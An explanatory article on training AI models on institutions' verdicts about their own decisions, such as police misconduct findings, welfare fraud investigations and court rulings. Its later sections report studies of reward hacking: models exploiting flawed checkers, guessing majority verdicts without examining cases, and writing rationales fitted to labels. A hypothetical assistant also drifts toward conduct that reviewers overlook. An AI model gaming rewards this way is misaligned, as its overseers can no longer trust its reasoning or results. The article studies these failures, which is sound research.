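# Training AI on institutions' verdicts about their own decisions

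## What does it mean to train a model on an institution's own verdicts?

Institutions check their own work. Police departments investigate complaints against their officers, appeal courts review the rulings of lower courts, and welfare offices recheck benefits they have already granted. Each check ends in a recorded finding, such as that the officer acted within policy, that the appeal fails, or that the recipient owes money back. Machine-learning developers find these records attractive because there are thousands of them, they are stored with the details of each case, and someone with authority has already made the judgment. A developer can train a model to predict the finding from the details, and the institution can then run the model on cases that nobody has reviewed.

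The model learns what the reviewers concluded, which will often match what happened. When it doesn't, consistent mistakes are worse than scattered ones, which mostly add noise. If reviewers tend to believe the officer whenever the only other witness is the person arrested, that habit appears in the records as regularly as the written rule does, and a model that fits the records well will learn the habit too.

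The same problem arises in other models trained on institutions' decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisations in criminal justice, health care, education and social services build predictive models from their own past decisions and outcomes. It points out that those decisions already mix official policy, priority categories and staff discretion. Most of the documented evidence comes from such predictive models in public administration. Language models rewarded for agreeing with verdicts are newer, and many conclusions about them are still inferred from the older systems.

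### From an incident to a label

On 26 October 2014, a caller in Charlotte, North Carolina, told the police that people were driving up and down a street and shooting from their car. Officers found a car that matched the description and pulled it over. Before it fully stopped, a passenger got out with a shotgun, and an officer fired. The passenger ran away. The police did not learn who the passenger was or whether the shot had hit anyone.

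The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *2014 Annual CMPD Internal Affairs Report* describes the two inquiries that followed. Homicide detectives investigated the shooting as a possible crime, and the district attorney declined to prosecute. Internal Affairs, which investigates the department's own employees, looked at whether the officer had followed policy and passed its file to a review board drawn from the chain of command. The board found that the force was not justified, and the officer resigned. Officers fired at people in six other incidents that year, and the board found all six shootings justified.

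Most uses of force get far less attention. The department counted 439 such events in 2014, and in most of them officers used only their hands. Policy requires the officer to report the event, and a supervisor then investigates and documents it.

Complaints are handled slightly differently. Internal Affairs investigates the allegations that matter most to the community, and a supervisor in the officer's chain of command investigates the rest. Either the chain of command or an independent board decides the outcome, not Internal Affairs. The board consists of supervisors and commanders from elsewhere in the department and one representative of a city committee outside the police. There are four possible findings. "Sustained" means the evidence proves the allegation, and "not sustained" means the evidence neither proves nor disproves it. "Exonerated" means the act happened but was proper, and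 "unfounded" means the allegation is false.

A finding can still change. An officer who faces suspension without pay, demotion or dismissal can appeal to the Civil Service Board, whose members the mayor and city council appoint. A member of the public can take some kinds of cases, including excessive force, to a Citizens Review Board, which makes recommendations to the city manager. The department cautions that its yearly figures may shift after publication because an appeal can overturn a finding. A copy of the database made in March may therefore contain a different finding for the same incident than a copy made in September.

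The verdicts in the file become labels when a developer writes a rule that turns each one into a value for a model to predict. *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Helsby and colleagues, 2016) sets out such a rule for Charlotte. Its "adverse events" include complaints that the department sustained, accidents and injuries that it ruled preventable, and uses of force, vehicle pursuits, searches and firearm discharges that it ruled unjustified. Under this rule, the October 2014 shooting is an adverse event and the year's other six shootings are not.

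The rule loses information by reducing four findings to two values. "Not sustained", which means the investigators could not tell, is coded the same way as "exonerated". Such findings are not rare. The department decided 28 allegations of improper force in 2014, and its published percentages work out to twelve sustained, twelve not sustained, three unfounded and one exonerated. Under the rule, the twelve allegations that the department said it could not resolve count as a clean record.

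Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, use police early-warning systems as their running example and note that a ruling of "unjustified" comes long after the incident. If a developer includes the case's current status in the model's inputs, that status can reveal the ruling during training. The model will then look far more accurate than it can be in use, when no ruling exists yet.

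### Truth, verdicts and two ways to go wrong

The truth, Y*, is what a verdict is supposed to record. In the Charlotte shooting, Y* is whether the officer's force actually broke the department's written standard. The definition of Y* has to name the standard. The district attorney was deciding about a criminal prosecution and the board about department policy, so their different answers need not contradict each other. The label, Y, is the value that a developer takes from the verdict and trains the model to predict.

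The label error is the difference between them:

Δ = Y − Y*

Let 1 stand for a breach of the standard and 0 for no breach. Then Δ is 0 when the reviewers were right, +1 when they condemned conduct that was within the rules, and −1 when they approved conduct that broke them. An error of −1, called a false clearance, is the natural worry when an institution judges itself, because every approval is then also a ratification, meaning that the institution endorses a decision it or its staff made. Label error is systematic when it depends on features of the case, such as the neighbourhood, the kind of force used or who complained.

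Charlotte's own figures show why such error is hard to see from the inside. In 2014 the department sustained 90% of the allegations its employees made against one another and 41% of those from the public. It attributed the gap to officers knowing better what counts as misconduct and complaining only when they are sure. That may well be true, but the figures are equally consistent with boards finding colleagues more believable than strangers.

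Such data can have missing verdicts as well as wrong ones. Suppose a department's officers use force 100 times in a year and break the rules in 20 of those cases. If they fail to report 30 of the cases, including 10 of the breaches, even perfect reviewers will find only 10 breaches. If they report all 100 but the reviewers wrongly clear half of the 20 breaches, the file will also show 10. A developer who sees only the file cannot tell which fault produced that count, but the two faults need different remedies. A department with missing verdicts has to find the events that never reached a reviewer. One with wrong verdicts needs an independent re-review, in which someone outside the chain that produced the first verdicts judges the same cases again.

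In one common form of the missing-verdict problem, which statisticians call selective labels, an earlier decision determines which cases get a recorded outcome. For example, a welfare office learns whether a recipient broke the rules only if it investigates that person. Methods for handling selective labels generally assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, but that assumption is in doubt when the outcome is itself a verdict.

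### Charlotte's early intervention model

The Charlotte model is an unusually well-described example of training on a police department's verdicts on its own officers. Two of its authors worked for the department. The aim was preventive. Many American police departments run an early intervention system, which identifies officers who may be heading for trouble so that supervisors can offer them training or counselling. Charlotte's existing system used fixed thresholds, such as three uses of force within 90 days, and applied the same ones to an officer on the midnight shift in a high-crime area as to one working mornings in the business district.

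Carton and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a model that predicted whether each active officer would have an adverse event in the next year. They used nearly everything the department recorded, including about 20,000 Internal Affairs records going back to 2002, 14 million dispatch events, 1.6 million traffic stops and 350,000 arrests, along with training histories, second jobs and neighbourhood statistics. From these they computed 432 features. The best-performing model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 50. They tested it by training on earlier years and predicting later ones.

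| | Threshold system | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and an adverse ruling followed | 43 | 48 |
| Flagged, and no adverse ruling followed | 624 | 427 |
| Not flagged, and no adverse ruling followed | 802 | 999 |
| Not flagged, but an adverse ruling followed | 40 | 35 |

The model flagged 12% more of the officers who later had an adverse ruling, and 32% fewer of those who did not. (The paper's introduction describes the 32% as a fall in false negatives, but the counts show a fall in false positives.) About one flag in ten was correct, up from one in sixteen before, which is a real improvement for a department with limited time for counselling.

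The improvement, however, is in predicting rulings. A "true positive" here is a flagged officer whom the department later ruled against. Some of the 427 "false positives" may be officers who did break the rules but whose supervisors cleared them or whose conduct nobody reported. The test cannot show how many, because its answers come from the same Internal Affairs records as the training labels. A model that had learned to expect false clearances would therefore score better for doing so.

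Carton and colleagues assume that the Internal Affairs data "reasonably represent the true distribution of adverse events and officer fault", but they acknowledge that this assumption may be flawed. Many departments screen complaints before entering them, and officers do not always record events faithfully, so verdicts can be missing from the data. They also note that the department settles almost all cases internally, with no outside agency involved, which can let wrong verdicts persist. They could not estimate how much either problem would matter because they lacked comparable data from other departments.

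The training data has the same value for the year, 0, for an officer whose misconduct never reached the files, an officer whom a board wrongly cleared, and an officer who did nothing wrong.

The adverse class is also broad, and a preventable car crash counts as much as an unjustified shooting. Department employees had 338 collisions in 2014, and the department ruled 175 of them not preventable. That leaves up to 163 adverse rulings on collisions, compared with the twelve sustained complaints about force. So the model's overall accuracy probably depends heavily on crashes and on rule violations that colleagues reported, where the facts are fairly clear. It is weak evidence of how well the model does on contested force, where the reviewers are probably least reliable.

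Past verdicts are also among the model's inputs. The most predictive features concerned an officer's earlier history with Internal Affairs. The paper takes this as support for the idea that some officers are at particular risk, since the earlier findings record cases where officials held the officer at fault. This is reasonable if the findings are sound. But if some officers have more forgiving supervisors, the same leniency produces both their clean history and their clean label, and the history will predict the label for that reason.

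According to the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *Internal Affairs 2023 Annual Report*, the threshold system ran until October 2017, and the department's work with the University of Chicago led to a machine-learning system that used more than 1,100 risk factors to rank every active sworn employee. In May 2023 the department moved to a platform bought from a vendor. Alerts on that platform still rely almost entirely on internal records, including sustained violations. There were 37 alerts in 2023, and in 32 of them the officer's chain of command recommended no action. The department sustained 15.6% of outside allegations in 2023, down from 35% the year before, and 14% of those about force. The drop may reflect a change in conduct, in complaints, or in the reviewers' standard of proof, but a model retrained on the new records will absorb it whatever the cause.

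Chicago's misconduct models, which other researchers built from that city's complaint records, raise the same questions with different data.

### Predicting a label and maximising a score

The Charlotte model is a classifier trained by supervised learning. The developer gives the model many cases with their labels, and the training procedure adjusts it until its predictions come close to the labels. Given a new case, the trained model returns a category or a probability.

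Developers of language models often add a different kind of training stage, called reinforcement learning. The model produces a whole answer, perhaps several paragraphs of reasoning and a conclusion, and the answer is given a score, called the reward signal. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple formula may compute the score, or the developer may train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate what score an answer deserves.

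One project did both with the same verdicts, which makes the difference easy to see. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models to predict whether ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had accepted or rejected a paper. In the supervised version the model reads the paper, and training raises the probability it gives to the word the conference chose, "Accept" or "Reject". In the reinforcement version the model reasons at length first, produces a group of attempts for each paper, and receives for each attempt

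r = 0.8 × (1 if the decision matches the conference's, else 0) + 0.2 × (1 if the format is correct, else 0).

Training then favours the attempts that scored above their group's average. Suppose eight attempts are all well formatted and two of them match the conference's decision. Those two earn 1.0, the other six earn 0.2, the average is 0.4, and the model shifts towards whatever the two had in common. The formula doesn't account for whether the conference was right, so if the conference rejected a good paper, training discourages the six attempts that recognised the paper's merit.

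On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the supervised models were right 68% of the time from images of the pages and 66% from the text. The reward-trained models were right 55% and 56% of the time, little better than chance. Konan and colleagues suggest that a single noisy bit, accept or reject, is a poor guide for training long chains of reasoning. They base the claim that it is noisy on two experiments at another conference, NeurIPS, in which separate committees judged the same papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. From one of those experiments, they estimate that the best achievable accuracy is roughly 80%. Few institutions judge their cases twice, and these experiments measure only how far two committees from one research community disagree, so they would not detect a prejudice that both committees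 share.

The two kinds of training also affect different parts of a model's output. A classifier can show its uncertainty by giving a probability, such as 60%. Rewarding a model for its final answer also shapes everything it writes before that answer. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe this effect at Meta, where they rewarded models for matching expert reviewers' labels on whether a post breaks company policy. When they rewarded only the label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. When they began with a supervised stage, the explanations kept their form, but the models increasingly wrote plausible rationales to fit the label, whether or not the policy supported them. In response, the team added rewards for the quality of the reasoning. This is a concern for models trained on an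 institution's verdicts, because a wrong verdict is harder to catch when it comes with a fluent justification.

### Other systems that learn from verdicts

The welfare systems are ordinary classifiers, like Charlotte's. In 2017, Rotterdam began using a model to estimate which benefit recipients were likely to commit fraud. According to an investigation carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom that obtained access to the model, found that it used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, in a city with about 30,000 recipients. The labels are selective because they cover only people the city had investigated.

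A police board that wrongly clears an officer helps the institution and its employee, but a fraud investigator who wrongly finds a violation in these investigations harms the recipient. Lighthouse Reports describes flagged people losing some or all of their benefits, or facing large repayment demands, over small errors. So there is no reason to expect label errors to be biased in the same direction in both settings, and a correction that suits one could make the labels in the other worse.

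Officials tend to answer that the model only selects and a person decides. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, a government entry on a municipal model of this type, states that an employee always carries out the investigation, and does so in the same way regardless of how the recipient was selected. This safeguards the individual but does not settle the question about training data, because the employee's finding is the kind of verdict such a model learns from. The municipality could not rule out that the model's inputs were related to nationality or origin, and it stopped developing an improved version.

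Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, it learned from historical data and used only 15 data points. The city reported there that, in its analysis, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system.

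Some work on language models from 2025 and 2026 builds true reward signals from verdicts. The closest match to an institution reviewing itself is *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025), which used judgments of the Supreme Court of India, each labelled by whether the court had accepted or rejected the appeal or petition. *ReGal* first trained a language model on 12,178 of these judgments by supervised learning. It then trained a separate reward model to recognise correct predictions, and used that model's output, 1 or 0, to train the language model further. About 47% of the training cases were rejections, and wherever a rejected case was an appeal from a lower court, the verdict ratified the judiciary's own earlier decision. The finished system did worse than supervised and commercial models on the standard measures, so *ReGal* is evidence that people build such rewards, but little evidence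 of how strongly they work.

*LegalEvolver* (2026) describes a reward that adds up scores for how well the model's answer matches the court's judgment on the applicable law articles, the charges and the prison term. No trained model grades the answers. The reinforcement learning stage used 1,448 cases, and in each round the developers kept the ones that were still difficult for the model after several attempts. This makes sense if difficult cases are the instructive ones, but a case can also be difficult because the court got it wrong and the facts support a different verdict. A filter of this kind would let such cases accumulate, though it is unknown whether that happened here.

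Meta's moderation models also belong with the reward signals, although the verdicts behind them concern users' posts, not the company's own conduct. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard and spend about two months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week, often after several rounds of correction. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched supervised training on tens of thousands. They do not discuss the risk that, with so few examples, a misreading shared by the people who wrote them will have little to dilute it.

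In peer review, *ReviewRL* (2025) rewards a model for rating a paper close to the average of its human reviewers' scores, with further rewards for format and review quality. It calls this average the "ground-truth rating", which treats the reviewers' verdict as true by definition.

Past verdicts can sway a language model even without training. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven models on requests for approval under written policies, with three earlier cases and their recorded outcomes in the prompt. Changing only those outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised one model's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Four of the seven models moved towards the recorded outcomes, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra showed no detectable effect. An added instruction reduced the effect but did not remove it. An institution may therefore pass on its old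 mistakes to a model just by letting it consult past cases.

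## How does an institution's error become the model's behaviour?

Moving the truth, Y*, to the other side of the label-error equation shows what a model has to learn from:

Y = Y* + Δ

Suppose a police department's files describe 400 takedowns at the end of foot chases, and the records are identical in every detail given to the model. The model must then give all 400 the same prediction. The usual training penalties, squared error and log loss, are lowest when that prediction equals the group's average label. If reviewers found 20 of the 400 unjustified, a well-fitted model predicts a 5% chance that each was unjustified, regardless of how many actually were.

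In general, write X for the features the model can see, and E[ · | X] for the average over all cases that share those features. The model's prediction, Ŷ, is then

Ŷ ≈ E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Δ | X]

The developer wants the model to predict E[Y* | X], the true rate of misconduct in cases of this kind. The model learns to predict that rate plus E[Δ | X], the reviewers' average error on the same cases. Training cannot separate the two because the records contain only their sum.

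Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warned that badly measured outcomes in health care can lead algorithms to reproduce or even magnify existing errors. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, applied the same framework to complaints against Chicago police officers.

### Random error and systematic error

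If the reviewers' mistakes average out to zero in every group of similar cases, E[Δ | X] is zero. The mistakes make the labels noisier, so the model needs more labels, but its predictions still approach the truth.

Verdicts with only two values rarely behave so well. Reviewers who often miss breaches and seldom condemn proper conduct push the average label down. To see what that does, let p be the share of cases with features X that truly broke the standard, m the share of those breaches that reviewers clear, and f the share of proper conduct that they condemn. The average label is

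E[Y | X] = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

If the miss rate m and the false-positive rate f are the same for every kind of case, and add up to less than 1, the average label rises in a straight line with the true rate. For example, if reviewers miss half of all breaches and record no false ones, true rates of 10% and 20% become label rates of 5% and 10%. The model understates both but still ranks them correctly, which is enough for a department that only wants to know which incidents to examine first. The remaining problem is that the model has fewer positive labels to learn from, but the effect can be surprisingly small. When Stoddard and colleagues randomly erased positive labels from Chicago's more reliable recent records, cutting the share of positives from 2.6% to as little as 0.25%, the resulting models still beat one trained on older, less reliable findings.

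The trouble starts when m or f changes with the features. A difference between two predictions may then come from the officers' conduct or from the reviewers' habits, and the model treats both as facts about conduct. The damage to accuracy has an exact form for a well-fitted model:

average squared error against the truth = (error of a model trained on the truth) + E[(E[Δ | X])²]

The added amount is the average square of the error the model has learned. More records of the same kind do not reduce it, because they only let the model estimate the reviewers' habits more precisely. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proves a related lower bound for linear regression and traces the loss to the same cause, a correlation between the labelling error and the features or the true outcome.

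### The clout predictor

Chicago received an average of 2,915 complaints a year about on-duty conduct between 2010 and 2018, and the city sustained 3.1% of them, or about 90 a year. With so few positive findings, much depends on which complaints get through. Stoddard and colleagues ask what would happen if an officer's "clout", meaning influence inside the department or the city government, affected whether investigators sustained a complaint. They split the variation in a model's predictions into parts:

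Var(Ŷ) = Var(Ŷ*) + Var(Δ̂) + 2 Cov(Ŷ*, Δ̂)

Var(Ŷ) measures how much the predictions differ from one officer to the next. Ŷ* and Δ̂ are the parts of Y* and Δ that the features can predict. A developer who sees that the model separates officers well knows that Var(Ŷ) is large, but can't conclude from this that Var(Ŷ*) is large too. Clout may be easier to predict from personnel records than misconduct is. In that case, most of the variation comes from Δ̂, and the department's model mainly predicts clout.

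An extreme, invented example shows how convincing such a model can look. Suppose 10% of officers commit misconduct in a given period, and nothing in the files predicts which ones. Half the officers have influential friends. Investigators sustain 50% of the true cases against officers without such friends and 5% of those against officers with them. The misconduct rates in the labels are then 5% for officers without influential friends and 0.5% for officers with them. Var(Ŷ*) is zero because misconduct is unpredictable, so every difference between the model's predictions reflects influence.

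A common score for such models is the chance that a randomly chosen officer with a positive label ranks above a randomly chosen officer without one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. The pure clout predictor scores 0.71. Stoddard and colleagues cite scores between 0.65 and 0.73 for six tools that predict whether defendants will be rearrested or skip court, so 0.71 would not look suspicious. (Their own test of Chicago's data found that label error did distort the predictions, though it did not swamp the signal.)

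Even if the files don't record an officer's influence, the officer's unit, rank, length of service and record of complaints that came to nothing may together reveal it well enough for a model to use. Giving a model more information can therefore make it worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses the example of predicting reoffending when the available label is rearrest, and shows that the right choice of predictors depends on how reoffending and rearrest are related. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, a resident who reoffends there is more likely to be caught. Adding the neighbourhood to the model may then improve its forecasts of rearrest while making its forecasts of reoffending less accurate. A developer who keeps every feature that improves the measured forecasts of rearrest will then keep the neighbourhood too.

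### A worked example with two types of force

A model can also rate the riskier of two types of incident as the safer one. Suppose type A is force recorded on camera, and type B is force seen only by the officer and the person arrested. 10% of type A incidents and 20% of type B incidents are actually unjustified. Reviewers catch 60% of the unjustified type A incidents but only 10% of the unjustified type B incidents, and they never condemn an officer wrongly.

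| Per 1,000 incidents | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unjustified | 100 | 200 |
| Reviewers find unjustified | 60 | 20 |
| False clearances | 40 | 180 |
| All clearances, right and wrong | 940 | 980 |

The labels record unjustified force in 6% of type A incidents and 2% of type B. A model that fits these labels well will rate type A as three times as risky, although unjustified force is twice as common in type B. If the department uses the model to choose which incidents to investigate further, it will send investigators to the filmed type A incidents, which reviewers were already judging fairly well.

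Because type B is truly twice as risky, the order reverses whenever reviewers catch type A breaches at more than twice the rate at which they catch type B breaches. In this example, they catch type A breaches at six times the rate.

The variance formula shows that predictions can vary little even when the learned errors are large. With equal numbers of each type, the variance is 0.0025 for the true rates and 0.0049 for the learned errors. The errors are higher for the type with the lower true rate, so the covariance term subtracts 0.0070, leaving a variance of only 0.0004 in the predictions. A developer would see a model that distinguishes the two types only slightly, because two large differences have nearly cancelled.

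The example also shows one way a model can magnify an institution's mistakes, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned. Suppose the department wants a plain finding for each incident instead of a percentage, and the model's only input is the type of incident. The most likely verdict for both types is "justified", so the model labels every incident justified. It therefore catches no breaches, even though the reviewers whose verdicts it was trained on caught 60% of those in type A.

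### Why a test on held-out verdicts looks fine

The Charlotte team tested its model against the same kind of verdicts used to train it. The two types of force show how misleading such a test can be. The table compares two forecasts for equal numbers of type A and type B incidents. Each forecast's score is its average squared distance from the outcome, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Error against the verdicts | Error against the truth |
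|---|---|---|
| Learned from verdicts: 6% for A, 2% for B | 0.038 | 0.142 |
| Correct: 10% for A, 20% for B | 0.055 | 0.125 |

On the held-out verdicts, the correct forecast has an error about 45% larger than the forecast with the risks backwards, so a developer choosing between them would discard the correct one. Checking calibration would not help either, because reviewers do find against the officer in 2% of the type B incidents to which the model gives a 2% risk.

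Fairness checks have the same weakness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes an employer that trains a hiring model on past performance reviews and then applies standard fairness metrics to held-out data. If the reviews were harsher on some groups than their work deserved, the model can pass the check because the metric relies on the same biased reviews.

Better evidence has to come from outside the verdicts, and whether anyone can obtain it depends on the outcome. Liu and colleagues, in their work on prediction in social systems, distinguish outcomes that nobody can observe, such as all the crime a person has committed, from outcomes that someone could measure but has not, such as a detailed assessment of a patient's health needs. Whether an officer's force broke a written standard falls between the two. An independent re-review can settle many filmed cases, but it may have little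 evidence to use when the only record is the officer's report. Most of the false clearances in the example are cases of this second kind.

### When clearance is the reward

So far the model has only made forecasts, which don't affect the incidents if people ignore them. Reinforcement learning changes what the model does, so an error in the reward signal can change how often the misconduct itself occurs.

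Suppose a department gives its officers an assistant that recommends how to handle an encounter, and each recommendation leads to force of either type A or type B. The developer trains the assistant with a reward of 1 when reviewers clear the officer and 0 when they do not. Recommendations that lead to type A earn 0.94 on average, and those that lead to type B earn 0.98. If the reward depended on whether the officer actually acted properly, type A would earn 0.90 and type B 0.80. Training therefore moves the assistant towards type B, whose abuses reviewers more often overlook.

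A gap of four points may seem too small to matter. But it recurs at every step, and the effect accumulates. In one standard idealisation of reinforcement learning, if q is the share of recommendations that lead to type B and t is the amount of training,

d/dt log(q / (1 − q)) = 0.98 − 0.94 = 0.04

The gap determines how fast the drift happens, but q approaches 1 however small the gap is, unless something counteracts the drift, such as the penalty that developers often add for straying far from the starting model. If the assistant begins with an even split, reviewers clear 96% of incidents and 15% are truly unjustified. By the end, these figures have risen to 98% and 20%. False clearances have risen from 11 to 18 in every 100 incidents, although the reviewers' habits have not changed. To a department watching its clearance rate, conduct would appear to have improved.

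Once the assistant has settled on type B, it also has less reason to recommend proper conduct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of mistaken rewards in language-model training. For errors that do not depend on the details of the answer, they give a formula for how much of the intended signal survives. In the notation used above, it is

J = 1 − m − f

J is the factor that multiplied p in the equation for the average label. For type A, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0 = 0.6, so behaving properly raises the average reward by 0.6. For type B, it is 1 − 0.9 − 0 = 0.1. An assistant that had drifted to type B would have only a sixth as much incentive to keep the force within the rules.

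No published experiment trains an assistant of this kind on police verdicts, so its behaviour is inferred from the arithmetic. But there is experimental evidence that language models find and use consistent errors in a reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, planting errors in a checker that had the right answers. When the checker flipped a fixed share of its decisions at random, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar accuracy. When it approved any answer containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly after the opening word, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. With "python", they began writing imitation computer code followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in that condition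 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the wrongly rewarded behaviour is before training and whether answers that show it are actually better or worse than average. Behaviour that was common and worse than average led to collapse, while behaviour that was rare and worse than average tended to die out before the model could exploit it. Type B in the example is common at the start and worse than average, the combination that led to collapse.

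The overall error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. In one condition, the checker approved wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues limited this range to one side, the checker made fewer mistakes but the models did worse, apparently because training now pushed them steadily in one direction. An institution that measured only how often its reviewers err could miss this problem, since occasional errors that all favour the same conduct may do more harm than frequent ones that cancel out.

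The planted errors in these experiments occurred every time the trigger appeared, whereas human reviewers are only somewhat more lenient towards some cases than others. Gupta and Joshi note that the models did not learn to exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. The survey's evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. It is therefore unclear whether a four-point difference in leniency would make a model drift within an ordinary training run, or how quickly.

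Replacing the reviewers with a model could make the drift more likely, because the model adds errors of its own and can repeat them without limit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a language model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase. After a model was trained against that judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

### When matching the verdict is the reward

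Most of the language models described in the previous section were instead rewarded for naming the verdict in a past case. Nothing they wrote could change what the court or conference had decided, so such a model can't steer towards lenient reviewers. It learns the reviewers' systematic errors much as a classifier does. Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that the harm is usually gradual. In one study they cite, replacing correct reference answers in mathematics with a model's own wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

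A model can also earn this reward by ceasing to examine the cases. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Verdict*) encountered this while training a language model to judge programs written for programming contests. The model received a problem and a candidate program, could write and run its own tests, and had to decide whether the contest's official judge would accept the program. Of the 20,000 programs in the training set, 85% were "unaccepted".

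In a diagnostic run, the reward depended only on whether the model's answer matched the official verdict. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also tested the programs less and less. The average number of tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to guess the majority verdict, since answering "unaccepted" every time would have been right for 85% of the training set.

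This was a single run, and the validation set came from hard problems, which may account for part of the gap between the rising reward and the flat accuracy. The fall in testing is harder to explain away. It also happened with good labels, because the official verdicts came from running each program on hidden tests. A lopsided record was enough to produce the shortcut without any bias in the reviewers. (For the final system, the team gave most of the credit for a rejection only when the model produced an input that broke the program.)

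Other developers have had the same problem. *StepWiser* (2025) trained a model to judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning and found that the model could score well by answering "correct" in most cases. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a model learned to game the reward when about 75% of its training samples were negative. Both solved this by training on equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

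The closest legal example comes from China, where prosecutors review police cases and decide whether to take them to court. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, rewarded a language model for matching the prosecutors' decisions and for correct formatting, and varied how often each decision appeared in training. When 55% of the training cases were ones that prosecutors had dropped for lack of evidence, the model learned to give that answer readily. It identified 91% of such cases in the test set, up from 24% before training. But only 8% of the cases to which it gave that answer had actually been dropped for lack of evidence, down from 64%. Some of this fall occurred because such cases were much rarer in the test set than in training, but the fall should have been smaller if the model had learned to weigh evidence.

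Lu and colleagues also found that some decisions were too unfamiliar for the model to learn. Prosecutors must drop a case when the law excludes liability, for instance because the suspect acted in self-defence. The untrained model rarely suggested dropping a case on these grounds, so it rarely earned a reward for doing so. Raising the share of such cases in training barely changed the reward.

Files on police conduct are often more lopsided than any of these training sets. Chicago sustained 3.1% of on-duty complaints, so a model that answered "not sustained" every time would match the city's finding 97% of the time. It would also be hard to train the model to answer differently. Gupta and Joshi point out that when training favours attempts that beat their group's average, as it did in *PaperScorer*, a group of identical answers provides no learning signal. This applies even to the rare sustained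 complaint, where every attempt is wrong.

False clearances would make the problem worse than in the programming experiment, where a model that tested every program carefully could in principle have matched nearly all the verdicts. With equal numbers of type A and type B incidents, a model that investigated each one and always reached the truth would disagree with the reviewers over every false clearance. It would match 96% of the verdicts on type A and 82% on type B, an average of 89%. A model that cleared every officer without reading the file would match 94% and 98%, an average of 96%. On these numbers, the model that never reads the file would earn more reward, and it would also score higher on a test set drawn from the same verdicts.

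Balancing the training set, as *StepWiser* and *Critique to Verify* did, would remove the advantage of always answering "cleared", but it would not correct the verdicts. If a developer keeps the 80 incidents that reviewers found unjustified and draws 80 of the cleared ones at random, type A supplies 60 of the unjustified findings and about 39 of the clearances, while type B supplies 20 and about 41. Roughly 61% of the type A incidents and 33% of the type B incidents in the balanced set would then be labelled unjustified. The model would start examining incidents again but would still rate type A as more dangerous.

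## What happens when the model's decisions shape the next verdicts?

Once an institution starts using a model trained on its verdicts, the model influences the data used to train the next version. The institution uses the model's output to choose which cases to open or to help decide them, reviewers record new verdicts, and the developer trains the next version on those. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes a model feedback loop, where the training data depend on decisions that followed earlier predictions, from an outcome feedback loop, where the decision changes the outcome itself. Both can occur when an institution uses a model trained on its own verdicts.

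Using the model to choose which cases to open creates a feedback loop. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year of each of the two types of force discussed earlier. The model trained on the old verdicts predicts that 6% of type A incidents (on camera) and 2% of type B incidents (no camera) were unjustified, although the true rates are 10% and 20%. If the department investigates only incidents with a predicted risk above 5%, it will review every type A incident and no type B incidents.

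The next model's estimate for type B depends on how the developer treats incidents that nobody reviewed. If the developer leaves them out, the old verdicts remain the only evidence and the estimate stays at 2%. If the developer codes them as clean, as happened in Charlotte to misconduct that never reached the files, the estimate drops to 1% when the new year's records are added, and it keeps dropping after that. Either way, 200 unjustified incidents a year go unreviewed, and no new verdict can show that the model is wrong.

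Researchers first studied this loop in police patrols. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran a commercial crime-forecasting algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. They found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied a simplified system in which patrols follow the crimes that officers find. They proved that if officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to another, every patrol eventually goes to the second district.

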